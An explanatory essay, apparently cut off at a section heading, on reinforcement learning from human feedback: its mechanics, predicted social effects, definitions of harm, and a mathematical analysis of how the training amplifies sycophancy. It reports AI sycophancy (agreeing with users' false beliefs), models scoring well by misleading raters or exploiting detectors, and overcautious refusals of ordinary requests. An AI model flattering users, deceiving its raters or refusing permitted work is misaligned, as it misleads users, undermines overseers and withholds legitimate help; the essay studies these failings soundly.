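# The social effects of training chatbots on human feedback, and whether harm can be avoided

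## How human feedback turns a language model into a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. People compare samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce output that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, Anthropic used it to build Claude, and DeepMind used it for its research chatbot Sparrow. Hundreds of millions of people now use such chatbots, so the habits this training instils are a social issue as well as a technical one.

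Learning from human feedback is older than chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. In a video game the reward can be the points scored, but defining a reward for a household robot is much harder. A program may also exploit a badly chosen reward, for example by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 that a program could infer its goal from people's comparisons. Comparing two attempts takes less skill than demonstrating a good one, so people can judge performances they could not give themselves.

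### What a pretrained model lacks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They collect a vast quantity of web pages, books and computer code, and the model learns to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next at each point in a passage. It can then write by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

A pretrained language model has a great deal of knowledge and some skill in reasoning, but it is a poor assistant. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, more questions or an insult, and the model has learned to continue in all these ways. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions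 helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the related example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception but not repeat it in half of its answers.

Developers instead wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, harmless", a standard formulation that Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently, asks for missing details, and redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is candid about its own abilities, and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to aid dangerous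 acts, and takes care with consequential advice. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the three aims conflict, most plainly when a user wants help in hurting someone else, and that views of what counts as harm differ between people and cultures. They left responsibility for the definition with whoever deploys the system.

Askell and colleagues also tried the easiest remedy. They placed 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before every user's message. The model continued in the same manner, and large models behaved noticeably better. But a model that imitates a humble expert may still wrongly imply that it can book a flight. They expected more from training that teaches a model which of two responses is better.

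### The training, step by step

RLHF usually starts with annotators (also called raters or labellers) writing good responses to a set of prompts. Developers then train the pretrained model to imitate these responses. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant, and it is the starting point for the rest of RLHF.

The starting model then produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and annotators mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Some papers call it a preference model. The link between the numbers and the choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

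P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that an annotator picks a. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50 percent. If a scores one point higher than b, P is 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, P is 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

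Only the gap between two responses' scores matters, and different kinds of disagreement can produce the same gap. If 60 percent of annotators prefer response a to response b, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores a about 0.41 points higher, whether each annotator was nearly indifferent or they were split into two camps with firm and opposite views.

In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human needs to be present. Formally, training looks for the model π that maximises

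E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives y in reply to x. The starting model is π₀, and the dot in π(·|x) stands for all possible responses taken together. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the responses π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ by averaging log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely gave.

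The number β sets the optimisation strength. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) divide the KL term by β, so a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training pushes harder towards high reward. Many other papers, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, multiply the KL term by β instead, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

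The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of β easier to see:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal trained model therefore gives the starting model's responses, reweighted by reward. The two answers above split annotators 60 to 40. If the starting model gives each of them half the time, the trained model gives the more popular one 60 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 5, and 98 percent when β is 10. Real training only approximates this ideal, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the model in small steps.

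The KL term is there because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. Its scores can be trusted for responses like those that annotators compared, but a model that moves far from its starting point produces responses unlike them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's first RLHF assistant, found that differences in score predicted human choices well for ordinary responses, but that the scores became unreliable when training drove them much higher. Without the KL term, a model can also end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

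### Three early systems

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, followed this outline closely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom they screened for how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, some of which they wrote themselves and the rest of which came from OpenAI's customers. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine responses at a time. This is an efficient way to gather comparisons, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then used PPO to train GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors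 agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. They preferred the trained models to GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for the company's later models, with supervised training on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning.

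DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow on two kinds of human judgement. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) drew up 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. In one task, annotators picked the best of several possible replies. In another, they tried to get Sparrow to break a single rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, and used the sum of the two scores for reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search the web and display a passage as evidence, which annotators could use to check its claims.

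Collecting judgements about rules separately from preferences lets developers see which rule a system breaks, which a single overall preference hides. The two judgements were not entirely separate in practice. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that they sometimes chose rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Sparrow's designers also replaced "honest" with "correct" in their list of aims because their methods did not address honesty directly.

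Claude grew out of two projects that Anthropic published in 2022. In the first, the RLHF assistant of Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the data would show what to avoid. The researchers gathered roughly 118,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second, and mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. One consequence was that the workers rewarded refusals to engage with awkward subjects, which taught the model to be evasive.

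The second project kept human ratings for helpfulness but removed them for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it, repeating these steps four times. Training on the rewritten answers produced a new starting model. A language model then compared answers in place of the human annotators. Given two answers and a principle, such as to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, it estimated which answer fitted the principle better. These estimates are called AI feedback. They trained the final reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then carried out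 reinforcement learning as before.

This system took human judgement about harm from a page of principles that anyone can read, instead of from tens of thousands of individual choices. But a handful of researchers picked those principles, in what they described as an ad hoc way, and proposed that a larger set of stakeholders should rework them.

### What developers had changed by late 2026

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. They noticed that one can turn the exact solution above around and solve it for the reward:

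r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends on the prompt alone

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels, leaving an expression for the annotators' choices in terms of the language model itself. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Both approaches can be called preference fine-tuning. They are engineered differently but use the same information about which response somebody preferred.

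Other changes alter the information used in training. For mathematics and programming, developers can check results automatically, by running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues point out that a skewed reward then comes from a badly specified check, whereas in preference-based training it reflects the people who gave the feedback. Automatic checking can't be used for questions about a failing marriage or a disputed election, because there is no test for the answers.

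Written statements of intended behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, have also become more important. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now generate artificial training data from such documents.

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the company scores each response during reinforcement learning on several signals at once, including whether it is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. The weights given to these signals shape the model's final behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which made ordinary users a source of ratings alongside hired annotators. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI also considers users' approval after training. Before deciding whether to release a model, it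 tests candidates on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the training still relies on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that post-training (everything after pretraining) had moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". Anthropic's formal disclosures are less specific. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus, which could mean choices by people, models or both. It seems safest to assume that human ratings remain one important input among several. They probably matter most for tone, tact and advice, where answers cannot be checked automatically.

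### What the reward measures

In these areas, a chatbot can also please users instead of helping them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's views, actions or self-image more than accuracy or sound judgement supports. Examples include agreeing with a mistaken calculation, praising a weak business plan, and taking the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only one account.

The RLHF objective does not refer to truth, the user's later welfare or anyone outside the conversation. These affect the reward only to the extent that annotators notice them and take them into account when choosing a response. An annotator reads a few messages and picks a response, without learning whether the advice worked. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that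 didn't work.

The same researchers found that a reward model trained on such choices strongly preferred a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors to a plain admission of ignorance. They had written both answers by hand, so the pair was unlike anything in the training data, and the reward model chose well on most of their test comparisons. Still, the mistake is understandable in a system built from quick human choices, since a reader in a hurry might well have made it too. Sharma and colleagues make the wider point that most preference data record short-term preferences, which may differ from a person's long-term interests.

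## What was predicted in 2023, and what "without harm" can mean

A few months after ChatGPT came out, Liu (2023) asked in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* whether RLHF could be "developed and used without negatively affecting human societies". Her answer was optimistic. She used published results, mainly those for InstructGPT, to argue what might happen as RLHF spread, and ran no experiments.

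Liu borrowed her terms from guides to social impact assessment, including one from the state government of Queensland. An impact is any direct or indirect effect, good or bad, and a benefit is an impact with a good result. Social impact is the net effect on everyone with a stake in the technology, from individuals and families up to nations. She compared everything with the social baseline, the state of affairs without the technology.

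She predicted net benefits in seven areas, and conceded a risk in most of them.

| Area | Why Liu expected a benefit | Risk she conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | RLHF makes models more truthful and less toxic, as InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3 | Propagandists could refine messages faster and mimic real people better |
| Value alignment | Human feedback conveys intentions that other training misses | Much depends on whose values the model learns, and no moral theory commands general agreement |
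| Bias | Ratings from a varied group of annotators can offset skewed data | RLHF is itself open to bias and misuse |
| Access and privacy | Smaller models perform well, so poorer regions can run them, and developers need less data | None under this heading, though she noted elsewhere that small organisations cannot afford large feedback datasets |
| Relations between cultures | Models that learn many cultures' norms could ease difficult conversations, for example between teachers and students | None under this heading, though she asked elsewhere how to reconcile conflicting values |
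| Industry | Systems that learn from experts adapt better to customer service, teaching, eldercare and medical decisions | Big technology companies could extend their lead, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and weapons could become deadlier |
| Work | Machines could take over tedious and dangerous tasks under human guidance | Automation could move jobs abroad and reduce employment at home |

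Some measurements supported the predictions about misinformation and value alignment, because OpenAI had already compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. The privacy prediction looks weaker. Liu reasoned that RLHF needs less training data and therefore less scraping of personal information, but the human ratings are used in addition to the web text from pretraining. A company that also trains on its users' thumbs-up clicks collects more data about them than before.

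Her baseline is ambiguous too. "Without the technology" could mean a world of chatbots that never had RLHF, or a world with hardly any chatbots, since RLHF helped to make them usable. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a pretrained model answers falsely 40 percent of the time and RLHF halves that rate. If people ask the old model a million questions and the new one a billion, false answers rise from 400,000 to 200 million. Whether people are worse informed then depends on what they would have read otherwise.

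### Four standards

Liu asked whether RLHF could avoid negative effects, but she concluded that its net effect could be positive, which does not answer her question. The difference is easy to miss because she defined social impact as a net effect, which already offsets some people's losses with other people's gains. A chatbot that helped a hundred million people write better letters and encouraged a few hundred in their delusions could still have a positive net effect. Liu also did not calculate the net effect or offer a way to weigh, for example, a lost job against a less toxic reply.

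"Harm-free" can mean at least four things:

- Nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without the technology.
- The total benefit exceeds the total harm.
- Nobody suffers harm that lacks a justification or goes without redress.
- The technology does less harm than the available alternative.

Almost nothing that hundreds of millions of people use could meet the standard of leaving nobody worse off. Penicillin would fail it because it kills a few patients with allergies. The standard is still useful because applying it requires looking for the people who are worse off.

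Liu in effect adopted the standard of net benefit. This standard suits a government choosing between policies. However, it sets no limit on what a minority may lose, and it requires measuring very different benefits and harms on a common scale.

People seem to judge medicine by something closer to the standard of justification and redress. Vaccines injure a small number of people, and several countries accept this and compensate them. Applying the standard to chatbots means asking whether users knew of a risk and accepted it, whether the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, and who pays afterwards. The standard is hardest to meet for people outside the conversation, such as a woman whose husband leaves her on a chatbot's advice, because they never agreed to any terms of use.

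Comparison with an alternative is the most practical standard for a developer, who has to choose between RLHF, AI feedback and a well-written prompt. But this standard is easy to meet if the alternative is bad.

### A definition of harm

To apply any of these standards, one has to separate harm from the average effect. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, did so by formalising a widely accepted idea in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their formula, for outcomes that one can list, is:

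h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x is the situation and y is the outcome. The default action ā is the point of comparison, such as giving no treatment, and U measures how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have followed the default action, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The max removes cases in which the person would have done no better under the default. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues then proved that

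average gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An average gain therefore fixes only the difference between benefit and harm. Consider 1,000 people with a worrying symptom who must decide whether to see a doctor. Without a chatbot, 600 of them would decide correctly. Chatbot A corrects 200 of the 400 who would have been wrong and changes nobody else's mind. Chatbot B is more persuasive. It corrects 300 of the 400, but it also talks 100 people out of a correct decision. If a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the results are:

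| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Average gain per person | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected benefit | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |

Both chatbots meet the standard of net benefit, but only A leaves nobody worse off. Richens and colleagues make the same point with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80 percent and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover, but the expected harm is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and doctors prefer the first.

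A randomised trial could not distinguish chatbot A from chatbot B, because in either case 80 percent of people would decide correctly with the chatbot and 60 percent without it. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice, so the trial can only provide limits on the share of people harmed. Since 20 percent decide wrongly with the chatbot, it harmed at most 20 percent and possibly none. Researchers can narrow this range if they find a group that does worse on average with the chatbot, such as people who had the right idea to begin with. An exact figure requires a causal model of how advice changes decisions, which would be hard to build for chatbot users.

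The figure also depends on the default action. Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing it, and use medical cases to explain why. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient, because the natural comparison is with a doctor who provides it. A passer-by who does nothing fails to help but does no harm, because he has no duty to treat anyone. A chatbot that never tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance leaves him no worse off than silence would, but worse off than a nurse on a telephone helpline would. Liu's social baseline is a choice of default action for a whole society.

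Harm is also harder to define when somebody else would have done the same damage. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Alice's theft leaves Bob no worse off. Richens and colleagues solve this by asking what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still acted as she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs, and Alice therefore harmed him. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a damaging chatbot does harm even if a competitor would have released one anyway.

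*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a rival definition based on a default level of wellbeing. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action could have led to a better outcome. Their counterexample is a drowning soldier. His officer does not swim out to him, and an enemy sniper shoots him. Had the officer tried, another sniper would have shot him instead. They argue that the rival definition counts the officer's choice as harmful, although the soldier would have died either way.

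### Training a system to avoid harm

If we can measure harm, we can also train against it. Richens and colleagues subtract λ·h from the utility that a system maximises, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. Any positive λ would favour chatbot A over chatbot B. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit to symptoms by only 2 percent. Nobody knows whether chatbots could avoid so much harm with so little loss of benefit, but the drug model shows that maximising an average can produce a lot of harm for very little gain.

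RLHF does not subtract harm in this way. Richens and colleagues proved that a reward model cannot, in general, learn to avoid harm from annotators' choices, even if annotators mark down responses that look damaging. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would leave the user at least as well off on average and do less harm. A learned reward model scores what happens without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. For any such score, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring behaviour strictly harmful, even if the developer retrains the system after the change. The proof requires only that the user cares about outcomes and not just about which action the system takes.

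The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, but not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. It also assumes that the score stays fixed, whereas developers can collect new ratings and train a new reward model. In practice, the theorem means that a chatbot that seems harmless under one set of conditions may not stay harmless when its users or their circumstances change.

### What better practice could fix

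*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 tractable problems with RLHF and 10 fundamental ones. It calls a problem tractable if developers could address it while still using RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take another method.

Careless annotators, unrepresentative recruitment and sabotage by an annotator are tractable problems. One fundamental problem is that people cannot judge difficult work. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Another fundamental problem is that a model can score well by misleading the people who rate it.

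Comparisons also lose information about how much an evaluator values each response. Suppose she always values response A at 1. She values response B at 10 in the 40 percent of cases where she recognises its merit, and at 0 in the rest. She will choose A 60 percent of the time, although her average score for B is 4.

The survey weakens Liu's prediction about bias. She hoped that a varied group of annotators would correct for skewed data, and recruiting such a group is a tractable problem. But developers usually pool the ratings in a single reward model that treats disagreement as noise. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem, because the majority's preferences prevail where annotators disagree. Annotators from a minority may then have little influence on the finished chatbot.

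A fundamental problem in this sense does not make serious harm inevitable. Casper and colleagues say the line between fundamental problems and others is not sharp, and that better methods can ease some of the fundamental ones too. They add that democracies do not satisfy everyone but still tend to be more acceptable than the alternatives. By that reasoning, a fair way of combining people's ratings could justify some of the losses it causes, though some people would still lose out. The researchers recommend using other safeguards alongside RLHF and want developers to disclose how they carry it out.

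### Whether the aims are compatible

Better practice also needs a clear target. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue that "helpful, honest, harmless" does not provide one. Askell and colleagues had already acknowledged that the three aims conflict. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that developers then trained models for these aims without settling what the terms mean.

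In their examples, each aim gets in the way of another. A model that avoids harm too strictly may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, or to tell a story about a trans person. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), adds that such refusals can themselves do harm by implying that a minority is an unsuitable subject. Helpfulness can also conflict with honesty. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is pleasant to use, but the phrase suggests emotions that, in their view, the chatbot does not have, and some users may come to treat it as a confidant or a partner.

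They also object to how Anthropic trained for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*, where a model picked the less harmful of two answers. Both answers might be harmful, so the model could pick a harmful answer as long as the other was worse. In effect, Anthropic used "harmlessness" to mean less harm than the alternative.

In their preprint, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call value alignment "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". The journal version is milder, calling it "misconceived" when people treat it as mostly technical. Their reasoning is similar in both. Values differ between communities and change over time, so they want laws, democratic institutions and the people a system affects to help determine what it should do. They also prefer smaller models with limited purposes, because safe behaviour is easier to define for them.

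A conflict between aims does not prove that RLHF does damage. Doctors also have to balance candour against kindness, and many do it well. The critique is more convincing about who sets the balance. When developers leave it to annotators' choices, nobody has to defend the result. The argument about honesty is more doubtful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say that language models lack the introspection to express appropriate uncertainty. But Casper and colleagues report that RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, which implies that its confidence matched its accuracy to some extent beforehand.

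Researchers still disagree about whether preferences are the right thing to collect. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) notes that developers tend to assume a model that satisfies people's preferences also shares their values, and that philosophers increasingly question this assumption.

### Which predictions researchers can test

Several of Liu's predictions concern what RLHF does to a model. Researchers can test these by comparing a model before and after RLHF, with everything else kept the same. This method suits predictions about truthfulness, toxicity, bias and expressed values. It also suits two narrower claims, that RLHF lets a smaller model perform as well as a larger one and that it can teach a model the norms of different cultures.

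The results may not support Liu. A summary by D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes a study in which RLHF improved results on machine ethics but not on toxicity, bias, truthfulness or privacy. This conflicts with the InstructGPT results that Liu relied on, so the effect probably varies with the model, the ratings and the test.

Such comparisons cannot show whether the public is better informed, whether cultures get on better, or whether poorer countries gain access to AI. Those outcomes also depend on prices, laws, which languages a chatbot handles, and how people use it.

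The predictions about industry and work are about AI in general, as Liu's own sources suggest. She drew mainly on a paper about deep reinforcement learning as a whole for the automation of manual jobs, and on a study of driverless vehicles for the movement of jobs abroad. Figures on firms' output or employment don't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because they reflect the entire product, including its pretraining, computing power and surrounding software, as well as the way managers reorganise work. RLHF may have mattered a great deal by making models easy to instruct, but a firm that buys a chatbot cannot usually buy the same one without RLHF for comparison. In programming, a rise in output may owe more to training with automatic checks than to training on human ratings. To measure the effect of RLHF, researchers would have to give similar groups of workers two versions of one model that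 differ only in that training.

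## What mathematical analysis predicts

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so researchers can work out some effects of the training mathematically. They have studied whether the training makes a chatbot agree more with its users' mistakes, and whose preferences prevail when annotators disagree.

### Why training can increase agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues prove in a few lines that the best possible model is the starting model reweighted by reward. Call it π\*:

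π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The inventors of DPO solved this equation for the reward, and the term that depends on the prompt alone is (1/β) · log Z(x). Substituting their expression into the objective gives, for any model π,

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z(x) depends only on the starting model, the reward and β, so training cannot change it. The last term subtracts the distance between π and π\*, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

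Now take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger weights e^(β·r) than correcting ones. Because A has only two values, the change also equals

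p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of its agreeing and correcting responses. When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the condition becomes simple. Agreement with the false belief rises if agreeing responses earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

Suppose a model chooses between one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and it agrees 40 percent of the time before training. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the agreeing answer, the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, from 40:60 to even, so the trained model agrees half the time. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees about 84 percent of the time, far more than the 60 percent of annotators who preferred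 agreement.

The factor p · (1 − p) means that a starting model that already knows its own mind is much harder to corrupt. With the same annotators, the results for two starting models are:

| β | Model that starts at 40% agreement | Model that starts at 1% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 84% | 7% |

The simple condition about average rewards can fail when β is large, because e^(β·r) gives very large weight to rare responses with very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. To illustrate, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one correction in ten is excellent and scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. From a starting rate of 40 percent, agreement rises to 45 percent at β = 0.5 but falls to 11 percent at β = 2, because most responses are then excellent corrections. Agreement can also rise despite a lower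 average score, if a few exceptionally charming sycophantic answers outscore all other responses.

### From annotators' choices to the reward

When there are many possible responses, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting ones depends on how annotators choose between them. Each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response has a log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing response. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average of these log-odds over all pairs equals the gap exactly. Shapira and colleagues treat this average as a measure of annotators' bias towards agreement.

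The gap can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99 percent of the time, annotators prefer agreement in 54 percent of comparisons. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.1, because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences. Weak optimisation would therefore make the model agree less.

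If annotators' choices do not fit the formula, a bias guarantees a positive gap only if it is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 20 and 80 percent, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above 0.125 is sufficient.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), whom Shapira and colleagues cite, found that annotators tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, other qualities being equal. If annotators reward agreement with whoever is asking, a model can learn to endorse opposite views from different users, so balancing the dataset between left and right would not help.

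Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since the rater then has the same misconceptions as the prompt writer. They did not test this, but it would be worth testing because the crowdworkers for Anthropic's first assistant rated replies in their own conversations, as do ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up button.

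### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics yields a correction. During training, developers would subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Among models that agree with the belief no more often than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF model in KL divergence. In the example with β = 5, m₁/m₀ is 7.6, so the penalty is ln(7.6)/5, or about 0.405. This cancels the gap in reward and brings agreement back down from 84 percent to 40 percent.

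The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but leaves the starting model's false agreement in place. Developers would need a detector that recognises agreement, and they would have to know which beliefs are false, or the chatbot would lose reward for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is hard to detect because people often reveal a belief only through how they phrase a question, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

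They did not train a model with their penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a similar agreement signal reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Neither team measured whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Measurements on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user, either a hint ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons,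 ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

On most prompts, truthful answers scored higher on average than answers that agreed with the user. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models.

The researchers next checked whether the gap predicted behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but raising N has much the same effect as raising β. When N is 10, an answer that outscores 90 percent of the model's answers becomes almost four times as likely to appear, and a middling answer becomes about 50 times less likely. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of Llama 3 trained with PPO was also more sycophantic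 than its starting model.

These results support the prediction about direction, although the best-of-N test was not very demanding. The same reward model measured the gap and then picked the answers, so the test mainly showed that the gap carried over to answers from a different model.

The figure of 30 to 40 percent is less certain. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have scored the answers partly on style. Some of the questions do not involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which outsiders cannot test. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and training that reaches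 the exact optimum.

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using AI feedback and written rules, which need not inherit annotators' biases. But the covariance theorem holds for any reward, so an AI rater that scored agreeable answers too highly would cause the same drift.

### How reward learning pools disagreement

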